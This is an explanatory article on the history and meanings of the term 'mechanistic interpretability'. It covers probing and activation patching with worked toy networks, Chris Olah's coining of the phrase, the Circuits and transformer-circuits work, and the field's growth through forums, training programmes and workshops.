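# The term "mechanistic interpretability": where it came from and what it means

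## What is being named, and what are the four things people mean by it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains neural networks by studying what happens inside them. A neural network learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so even the people who trained it don't know what it learned. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced the phrase in 2020. Workshops, surveys and grant programmes now use it, but researchers disagree about which work it covers.

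Two studies of the same language model show the difficulty. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word of a text. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word position to another. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) asked which parts of GPT-2 small and its larger siblings produce gender stereotypes. In their worked example, a model that reads "The nurse said that" gives "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent. When "man" replaces "nurse", "she" falls to 2.4 percent and "he" rises to 31.5 percent. The team then kept "nurse" in the sentence, set chosen neurons to the values they would have had for "man", and measured how much the prediction changed. They ran a similar experiment on attention heads with other sentences. In GPT-2 small,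 changing ten heads had as much effect as changing all 144. They called the method causal mediation analysis, borrowing the name from the statistics of cause and effect.

Two years later Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small picks the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the right name, here "Mary", in 99.3 percent of cases. The team replaced the output of individual heads with values from sentences about three unrelated people, looked for the replacements that weakened the preference, and worked backwards from the prediction until they had a set of 26 heads that account for most of it. The first sentence of their abstract places the work in mechanistic interpretability. Their technique traces the influence of one head on another in finer detail than the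 2020 study did, but they describe it as a generalisation of what Vig and colleagues introduced. Both papers apply the same basic operation to the same model, but only the later one uses the label.

### The basic terms

A network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input.

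A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a curve. A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many activations, rather than to a single neuron. Usage varies here too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally influence it.

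A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the weighted connections between them, that carries out some computation. The 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small form one. They point out that it is coarser than the circuits Olah's team described in 2020, because its parts are whole attention heads rather than features.

A saliency map is a picture showing which parts of an input most affect a model's output. For an image classifier, researchers usually compute a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. They then shade the image accordingly. The map shows which pixels matter, but not the steps the classifier takes to get from them to its answer.

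A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from a network's activations alone. To train one, researchers record the activations for many inputs and label each input with the property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe accurately predicts the labels of inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the property.

Activation patching means replacing an activation with its value from another input and measuring the change in output. It is also called interchange intervention and causal tracing, among other names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved value.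 If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats this for each of the other activations of interest.

The result depends on the choice of prompts, because patching can only detect what differs between them. If the other prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same procedure would have located where the model represents the language of the text.

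### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand makes the difference between probing and patching exact. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Between input and output sit two hidden units, whose activations are h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. The output is

y = 3·h1 + 0·h2.

Only four inputs are possible.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
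| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network represents x2, and trains a probe on h2. The probe only has to output the value of h2 to be right in all four cases. A probe that predicts x1 from h1 is just as accurate. The two hidden units therefore look equally informative under probing.

Now the researcher patches. On the input (1,1) both hidden units have the value 1, and the researcher saves those values. On the input (0,0) both units are 0 and so is y. Overwriting h2 with the saved 1 leaves y at 3·0 + 0·1 = 0, but overwriting h1 instead raises y to 3·1 + 0·0 = 3. Likewise, starting from (1,1), where y is 3, setting h2 to 0 leaves y at 3, and setting h1 to 0 instead lowers it to 0.

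Both results are correct, because the probe detects information that is present and patching detects what the output depends on. The network's only working circuit runs from x1 through h1 to y, with weights 1 and 3. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, h2 would not count as a feature because it affects nothing, even though it predicts x2 perfectly.

A saliency map of this network would also be correct but incomplete. The gradient of y is 3 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the map would mark x1 and leave x2 blank. It would look the same for a network with the hidden units swapped, where h1 = x2, h2 = x1 and y = 0·h1 + 3·h2. Patching h1 would distinguish the two networks, because it can change y only in the original one.

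*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) had already given a more misleading example, a network that takes three numbers i, j and k and returns their sum. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and another holds k. The output copies the unit that holds the full sum and does not depend on the other two. A researcher might guess that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Probes would appear to confirm the guess, since they can read both i + j and k without error, but patching refutes it. On the input (1,2,3), the output is 6. The researcher replaces the activation that holds i + j with its value from the input (4,5,6), which is 9. If the guess were right, the output would now be 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6.

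In these toy networks, the zero weights settle whether a component affects the output. In a larger network, a patch that changes nothing is weaker evidence that the component plays no part. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that switches on if either of two others is on. When both are on, switching one off by patching doesn't change the output, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Starting with both off and switching one on would reveal the connection. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had been idle began copying it instead.

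The gap between information being present and being used also appears in networks that weren't designed to illustrate it. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving a picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports probes that recover the state of the board from the network's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a simpler, linear probe could also do this if it classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. The probe was 99.6 percent accurate at its best layer.

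Nanda and colleagues did not take that figure as proof that the network used the board, because probing is "correlational, not causal". They pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, to make one player's disc register as the other's, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. This intervention adds a direction, whereas patching copies a value from another run, but both test whether the network uses what it represents. The result showed that the network represented the board and that its predictions depended on it.

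### Four senses of the phrase

Whether the probe on h2 counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on what the phrase means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses. Two are technical and concern what the research does, while the other two, which they call cultural, concern who does it or the field it belongs to.

| Sense | What it covers | Probe reads x2 from h2 | Patching h1 changes y |
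|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network's internal parts produce its output | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research that comes from the community calling itself mechanistic interpretability | Depends on who did it | Depends on who did it |
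| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, above all on language models | Yes | Yes |

The narrow technical sense requires research to examine what lies between input and output and to establish cause and effect there. The probe on h2 meets only the first condition. Barez and colleagues use nearly the same conditions in their survey and explicitly exclude probing alone. They include a probe once somebody has used its findings to intervene on the model, so the Othello study would qualify. It is less clear how complete a causal account has to be. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

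The broad technical sense has no causal condition. Reading x2 from h2 qualifies because it describes an activation, and a printout of the two output weights, 3 and 0, would also qualify. This usage is common. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, reports that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method, though it existed long before the label.

In the narrow cultural sense, whether work counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the researcher's community, not the content of the experiment. Two people could train the same probe on h2, and only one of them would have done mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by whether its lead authors came into the field through mechanistic interpretability and the AI safety circles around it, or have close ties to the computational linguists who were already analysing language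 models.

This is also the only one of the four senses that separates the two GPT-2 studies. Both intervene on a model's internals and measure the effect, so both qualify in either technical sense, and both are plainly interpretability research. But Wang and most of the co-authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count their paper among the mechanistic community's early conference publications. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the 2020 study, is by contrast a founder of BlackboxNLP, the computational linguists' own interpretability workshop.

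The broad cultural sense includes everything described so far, whoever did it. It also includes the saliency map of the two-unit network, even though that map contains no information about the hidden units. Olah had wanted to distinguish the new work from saliency maps.

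## Who coined the phrase, and what was it meant to exclude?

Olah gave the reason for the name in two social media posts in 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. In about 2018 Olah was working at Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, where many colleagues were deeply sceptical of saliency maps. Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague said matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put this colleague off the entire subject. Olah wanted a name that would show such sceptics that the new work was different, so that they might "give it a second look".

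Olah then started the interpretability team at OpenAI and used the phrase for its goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms. In the network with two hidden units, this means reading the weights and working out that the network multiplies the first input by three and ignores the second.

These are recollections from about six years later, but a document from the time supports part of them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) dates Olah's first attempts at this kind of work to 2018 and mentions "some anxiety" among interpretability researchers that others did not take them seriously. The essay contrasts its approach with work that tries to give a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, but it never argues against saliency maps by name.

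### What had gone wrong with saliency maps

Experiments supported the scepticism. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, tested whether a saliency map would look different if the network had learned nothing.

They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed saliency maps for its decisions. They then replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps. They continued down through the network, layer by layer, until none of the trained weights remained. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change along the way. They compared the maps by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

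The same test works on the two-unit network. On the input (1,0), the gradient is 3 for x1 and 0 for x2. If the output weights change from 3 and 0 to 0 and 2, the gradient becomes 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. The map changes with the weights, so the gradient method passes. A method that shades every input with the value 1 fails, because it marks x1 both before and after the change. Its map depends only on the input, so it would be the same for any network.

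Two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested had roughly this fault. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM combines those outlines with a coarser map of important regions. Both still produced much the same outlines after the team randomised the upper layers. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which is the coarser map on its own, passed the test. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image were harder to judge by eye, because the image remains visible in the product.

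This matters because people use saliency maps to check what a model has learned, such as whether a classifier recognises a disease by a hospital's mark on the scan. A map that barely changes when the model's training is erased can't reveal this. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detection, a standard image-processing technique that outlines objects without any training. The fault was hard to notice because an outline that fits the object looks like a good explanation.

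The experiment doesn't justify the verdict of Olah's colleague on all interpretability, or even on all saliency maps. Passing it also proves little, since the plain gradient passes but can't distinguish the two-unit network from the version with its hidden units swapped. The quoted passages from Olah's posts don't mention this study, which was one of several. Saphra and Wiegreffe list papers critical of saliency methods from 2016 to 2020.

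### What Olah's team did instead

The team published its alternative as the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles that appeared between March 2020 and April 2021 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Most of the work concerned InceptionV1, an older image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. The team planned to study it neuron by neuron and work out how each one connects to the others.

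Curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, received the most attention. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of them in one layer. The images they generated to make these neurons respond as strongly as possible all showed curves. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them, and the categories matched its activations well. The team also drew artificial curves, which produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average.

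When the team weighted images by how strongly the neuron responded, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 percent of its total response. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake.

To explain how the neuron detects curves, and not only what it responds to, Olah and colleagues looked at the weights that connect it to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between one simple detector and one full detector form a five-by-five grid. If both detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve, so the full detector responds when small pieces of curve lie along the path of a larger one. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path and suppress the full detector.

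An account like this describes the network's weights, so it can't stay the same when the randomisation test replaces them. It can still be wrong, so Olah and colleagues proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and built curve detectors from scratch, setting the weights by hand according to the algorithm they had found. The handmade neurons responded to curves approximately as the trained ones did over a range of sizes and orientations.

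The team kept some of the arithmetic behind saliency maps. To see why a neuron responded to a particular photograph, *Curve Detectors* multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to the neuron. These products, plus a constant, add up exactly to the neuron's value before any cut-off that sets negative values to zero. No such simple sum connects the pixels to the final answer, because many layers with cut-offs lie between them. Olah's name ruled out a picture of the input as the finished explanation, but gradients could still help to find one, and later work under that name used them openly.

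The team expected the curve detectors to take a week but spent months on them. Some neurons were also hard to analyze this way because they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic and describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

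### When the phrase reached print

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Olah coined the phrase and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread. In slides for a 2024 workshop, they narrow the date to March 2020, when *Zoom In* appeared.

The wording of *Zoom In* does not support this, as it never uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". A note at the end about who did what describes the work Olah began in 2018 as understanding "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote as the essay's aim. The same note mentions neurons that the team "understood mechanistically". In the essay itself, the authors call their subject "circuits" and hope for a new "zoomed in" field of interpretability.

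The phrase is also missing from *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which deals with rotated and mirrored copies of the same feature. It does not appear in the main text of *Curve Detectors* or of two articles from early 2021, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021). The latter comes close with "mechanistic details", meaning how a group of neurons is built and how later layers use it. The thread's front page, which summarises all nine articles, doesn't use the phrase either.

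If the thread printed the full phrase, it was most likely in *Curve Circuits* or the last two articles, *Branch Specialization* and *Weight Banding*, which would put the first printed use in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote no sentence from the thread that contains both words. "Mechanistic" was in print by March 2020, and the full phrase by December 2021, when Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company Olah had joined, defined it in a report.

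None of this contradicts Olah's claim to have introduced the phrase, since a name can circulate in conversation long before anyone publishes it. Olah had presented the ideas from *Zoom In* in a 2019 keynote and informally at several research institutes. The thread also had an open Slack channel, with more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out and more than 600 when *Curve Circuits* did. The usual date of 2020 fits the start of the published project better than it fits any known printed use of the phrase.

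### Earlier relatives

Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, came close to both the phrase and the idea in a 2018 online post, "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning". He wanted tools that take a trained network and produce something like pseudocode, an informal description of a program, for the algorithm it carries out. He wanted AI developers to be able to understand this description without running the network.

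The pseudocode could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each step had its own pseudocode, and so on down to pieces of the network small enough for a person to work through with pen and paper within an hour. Filan also required the description to be faithful, meaning that substituting all the small pieces back in should produce the original network or something very close to it. A description that split a long network into a first half and a second half would be faithful but useless, because nobody could understand either half.

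This is very close to Olah's goal of mapping weights to algorithms, though Filan spelled out more of what success would require. Filan was looking for research that would help make AI systems safe, while Olah remembers trying to win over colleagues who had given up on interpretability.

Olah and Filan were certainly in contact. *Zoom In* and *Visualizing Weights* both thank Filan, and the December 2020 article on equivariance thanks Filan for detailed remarks on drafts. But none of these acknowledgements credits Filan with the word "mechanistic", and Olah's posts, as quoted, do not mention Filan. *Zoom In* is careful about such debts, naming the person who pointed out a parallel with Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science and the two who introduced Cammarata to the idea of circuit motifs, patterns that recur across circuits. The absence of a similar credit to Filan is only slight evidence against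 borrowing, because people often pick up a word without noticing where they heard it.

Computational linguists used related vocabulary as well. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 MIT doctoral thesis, on neural networks for translation and speech recognition, as an example of researchers using "mechanisms" for the way a network implements an algorithm internally. They trace the usage to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who argued in 1976 that scientists should study the nervous system at several levels: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the physical hardware. The idea was therefore available to people outside Olah's circle in 2018, though Saphra and Wiegreffe don't suggest that Olah took it from the thesis.

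Chemistry has a similar expression with a different meaning. Chemists use statistical models to predict from a molecule's structure whether it will be toxic. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, agreed on principles for validating such models, the last of which is that a model should have "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible". The mechanism here is the chemical or biological process that makes the substance harmful, and chemists check whether the properties the model relies on make sense given that process. Olah's phrase refers to the mechanism inside the model. The claim that Olah coined it therefore concerns its use in AI, and researchers in other sciences may well have put the same two words together earlier.

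### From microscopes to compiled programs

The December 2021 definition rests on a comparison with software, but the main comparison in *Zoom In* was with biology. Olah and colleagues liken their work to the first observations of cells under a microscope. Their three central claims are that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They model these on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. They call their own claims speculative and note that Schwann's third turned out to be badly wrong.

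The language of reverse engineering, or taking a finished product apart to work out how it functions, appeared in the thread within months. *Curve Detectors* describes the prospect of "completely reverse engineering" neural networks if their neurons and connections prove meaningful. Many neurons are rotated copies of one another, and in December 2020 Olah and colleagues explicitly compared finding such a family to finding the same function repeated throughout a program's code. A researcher who understands one copy doesn't have to start again with the next. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the comparison between networks and code back to a 2015 blog post by Olah.

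*Visualizing Weights*, from February 2021, develops the analogy furthest. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and a visible structure. A compiler translates it into a binary, a long series of elementary instructions that a processor can run but people find very hard to read. In the analogy, the network's weights are the instructions, and its neurons are like the registers or variables that hold values while the program runs. Someone reverse engineering a binary has to invent names for those values. For neurons, Voss and colleagues use feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a neuron. The image serves as an automatic name for that neuron.

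A network's weights are hard to follow even when all of them are available. To see how a neuron influences another several layers later, the team often multiplies the weights in between, ignoring the steps that set negative values to zero. They call the results expanded weights and warn that these can mislead. Their example is a boundary detector, a neuron that responds where one object ends and another begins. One cue is fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

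A simplified version shows the problem. Let a be the amount of fine texture on the left and b the amount on the right. One hidden unit computes h1 = max(0, a − b), and another computes h2 = max(0, b − a). The boundary detector adds them:

y = h1 + h2.

Without the cut-off at zero, the sum is (a − b) + (b − a) = 0, so the expanded weights make fine texture on the left appear to have no effect. But if b is 0, raising a from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1, and if b is 2, the same change lowers y from 2 to 1. These opposite effects cancel in the expanded weights. Voss and colleagues found this in InceptionV1, where high-frequency patterns excite a boundary detector in some contexts and inhibit it in others. Multiplying a network's weights together is therefore not enough to reverse engineer it.

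The biological analogy continued alongside the software one. Two months later, *Branch Specialization* described interpretability as a kind of "anatomy of neural networks", and *Weight Banding* compared patterns in the weights to tissue under a microscope. But the definition came from the comparison with a binary.

### The definition of December 2021

By then Olah had turned from image classifiers to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) contains what Saphra and Wiegreffe identify as the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. The paper defines it as the attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might turn complicated binaries into "human-readable source code".

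The 2021 definition requires an account that describes the computation in detail and that a person can read. The first requirement excludes a list of influential words or pixels, as well as a probe that only finds information in the activations. The second excludes a complete printout of the weights, which describes the computation perfectly but doesn't make it readable, just as a binary is no substitute for source code. The printout would count under the broad technical sense, so the 2021 definition is stricter.

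Elhage and colleagues showed what meeting both requirements could look like in very small models. They studied transformers with at most two layers, whose layers contained only attention heads. In one-layer models, they could read rules directly from the weights, without running the model. Under one rule, "mind" is more likely to come next if "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in". Under another, "bay" is more likely if "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "at".

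The weights also revealed a mistake the model was bound to make. The current word affects how strongly an attention head attends to "keep", but what the head adds to the prediction depends only on "keep". A head that has learned "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. A saliency map could show that "keep" and "in" influenced a prediction, but it would not explain why the same head must also produce the wrong combinations.

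The definition does not name a method, so researchers could read weights, record activations or intervene on the network. It does not require an experiment to confirm an account, although *Zoom In* had proposed editing the weights and *Curve Circuits* had rebuilt the neurons by hand. It sets no standard for how closely the readable version must match the network, whereas Filan had asked for a version that could replace it. It also does not specify how much of a network an account must cover. Wang and colleagues used 26 heads in GPT-2 small to explain how the model handles one kind of sentence, which leaves nearly everything else it does unexplained.

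The analogy also implies that there is readable source code to recover. A binary usually has source code because a person wrote the program, but nobody wrote any for a trained network, and there may be no short, readable version of everything it does. The definition requires only an attempt, so research can qualify even if it finds no such version. Read literally, the definition also covers only transformers, which would exclude the image classifier on which Olah's team had developed the approach.

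## How did one team's phrase become the name of a field?

Anthropic soon dropped the restriction to transformers. In May 2022, its researchers published *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, which includes a short section headed "Mechanistic Interpretability". The section describes the aim as reverse engineering the computations "performed by the model", without specifying the kind of model, and cites the earlier work on image classifiers as part of the same subject.

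Anthropic published most of this research on its own website. Its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the successor to the Distill series, opened in December 2021 with the paper that defined the phrase. The team also posted exercises, informal video talks and some of its software, which gave outsiders material to practise with. In March 2022 it added a report on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", these heads make the model more likely to predict "B" next.

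"Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases", an informal note from June 2022, is the only item listed in the thread up to November 2025 with the full phrase in its title. Readers mostly met the phrase in the text of the reports, which used it heavily, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note.

### Forums, tutorials and a training programme

Outside Anthropic, the phrase spread mainly through websites and chat groups. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 researchers shared most work under this name on blogs, on Discord and Slack, at invitation-only workshops, and on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two forums read by people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Few of the findings reached academic venues, or even the servers where researchers post papers before peer review.

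Some people in these circles deliberately kept their work off such servers because they feared that a better understanding of language models would help companies build more dangerous ones. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan posted an essay on the two forums titled "Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?" Chan later helped organise the first workshop on the subject at a major academic conference.

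Newcomers could learn the subject without enrolling at a university. Neel Nanda, who had co-written the December 2021 paper, published a guide and glossary in 2022. Nanda and Joseph Bloom also released TransformerLens, a free software package for examining a language model's activations. In 2023, Callum McDougall published coding tutorials on the main techniques. The organisers of the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop called such materials "a significant contributor to the rapid growth of the field". Nanda was one of those organisers, so he was partly judging his own work, but the materials did let anyone with a modest computer repeat a published experiment on GPT-2 small.

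The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains people for AI safety research, also offered newcomers mentors. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. An online encyclopaedia article, *Mechanistic interpretability*, reports that 20 percent of the research projects in MATS's summer 2023 cohort were on the subject. A year later, MATS still listed mechanistic interpretability among its research areas, along with evaluations and AI governance. Scholars in the 2024 cohort spent ten weeks doing research in Berkeley, and one of them co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

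Much of the money came from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that these charities have given "millions" in research grants for mechanistic interpretability. They cite Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, as well as the Long-Term Future Fund and PhD fellowships from the Future of Life Institute. They give no total or yearly breakdown, so their account doesn't show whether the grants came before or after the field's growth.

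Smaller sums paid for meetings. Manifund's *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision* is a funding proposal for an event intended for CVPR, the main computer vision conference. Olah's team had developed its approach on image classifiers, but by then the phrase was so closely tied to language models that researchers working on images needed a separate workshop.

### The first conference papers and meetings

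Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first conference papers self-described as mechanistic interpretability to a major academic meeting, the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). One was Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name, which had been online since November 2022. The other was "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability", by Nanda, Chan and three co-authors. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, learns the general rule behind them. The paper's abstract, as quoted in the LessWrong post *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, explains mechanistic interpretability as "reverse-engineering learned behaviors into their individual components".

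In a social media post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Nanda described putting "a bunch of effort" into rewriting the grokking work in more academic language for peer review, in the hope of interesting academics in the subject.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted a mechanistic interpretability conference the same year. Saphra and Wiegreffe count it among the invitation-only meetings, though the speakers included people who had long studied language models in computational linguistics. In 2023, BlackboxNLP, a computational linguistics workshop, invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel discussion on the phrase. By early 2024, a tutorial at a European computational linguistics conference included a section titled "What is mechanistic interpretability? You're not the only one asking!"

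Meanwhile, companies were putting the phrase in team names. According to the encyclopaedia article, Nanda started a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind in February 2023. The article also lists Apollo Research, founded in May 2023 to evaluate AI models and study their internals, and Goodfire, an interpretability startup founded in 2024.

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a large machine learning conference took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024, as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, called it the "first academic" workshop on the subject and "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". The organisers came from Oxford, Tel Aviv University, Berkeley, MIT, Google DeepMind and a small research group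 called Pr(AI)²R. They received 143 submissions and accepted 93. Olah spoke by video link, and Saphra sat on the panel. A separate series, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, also began in 2024. Its organisers included David Bau of Northeastern University and Max Tegmark of MIT.

That year Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people about to start PhDs which research area excited them most. "Overwhelmingly the answer was 'mechanistic interpretability'," Rush wrote in a post, adding, "Not sure how that happened". This is an anecdote, and Rush didn't give the number of people or explain who they were. A professor who works on language models is also likely to meet students with similar interests. Still, Rush's surprise suggests that the phrase had spread faster among students than among their prospective supervisors.

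### From research groups to a chief executive's essay

By January 2025, researchers at a wide range of organisations were using the label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a shared agenda for the field, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and from universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. It also has authors from the training programme MATS and from Decode Research, which a MATS scholar helped to found.

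Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, introduced the phrase to a broader audience in 2025 with his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that people need to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He sets a goal for Anthropic that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He also asks governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

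Amodei uses the full phrase mainly to tell the field's history, and dates its "early era" to 2014, six years before the Distill articles. In the recommendations he almost always writes just "interpretability", so a policymaker who read the essay for its advice would take away the shorter name. Amodei also had a stake in the field. Anthropic had made this research central to the company from its founding, was investing in interpretability startups, and hoped that being able to explain its models' decisions would give it a commercial advantage.

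In a footnote, Amodei says he had heard reports that ICML rejected a "very popular" mechanistic interpretability workshop on "seemingly pretextual grounds", which he took as a sign of cultural resistance in academia. The workshop's organisers list editions at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026 but none at ICML 2025, which is consistent with a rejection but doesn't show the reason for it. Rejection is also the normal outcome for a workshop proposal. ICML (2026) accepted 44 of 247 proposals for 2026, fewer than one in five, and had received about 150 the year before.

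The workshop returned on 7 December 2025 at NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). It received 320 submissions, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put attendance at more than 600 in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the next edition. Six days earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had announced a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate safety problems, though it kept "mechanistic interpretability" in its name.

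### 801 submissions

The third workshop, held at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, received 801 submissions, two and a half times as many as the previous one seven months earlier. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters, so the programme chairs accepted some of the other papers as virtual posters only.

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) doubted that all of this was growth in research. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, they describe reading some abstracts three times without working out what the paper claimed. They rejected 59 submissions before review because of incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. They also ran every submission through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and found that the estimated share had risen with each edition of the workshop. Pangram assesses only the style of the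 writing, so a high score doesn't show whether the experiments were sound. But papers with high scores were much less likely to be accepted, and more than 90 percent of the papers the chairs chose as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged.

Papers with a single author rose from about 9 percent of submissions in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026, and these tended to contain more AI-generated text than average. Total submissions grew from 143 to 801 over the same period. Without single-author papers, they grew from about 130 to about 600, which is still more than a fourfold increase. The remaining papers may also contain AI text, and the excluded ones may still have value. Arditi and colleagues point out that major AI conferences are growing roughly exponentially, and they don't try to separate the effect of AI writing tools from the arrival of new researchers.

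Journalists also covered the subject. Newsroom America, a website that monitors other outlets, filed two MIT Technology Review stories from 2026 under "mechanistic interpretability". One, in July, was about Anthropic's discovery of a "hidden space" in its models that influences their reasoning. The other, in October, was about a 26,000-word blog post by Nick Cammarata, who had co-written the Distill articles on curve detectors and now works at Goodfire. Cammarata argued that neural networks may be easier to understand than people had thought. Newsroom America chose the tag, so it shows how an editor outside the field classifies such stories, but the magazine may not have used the term itself.

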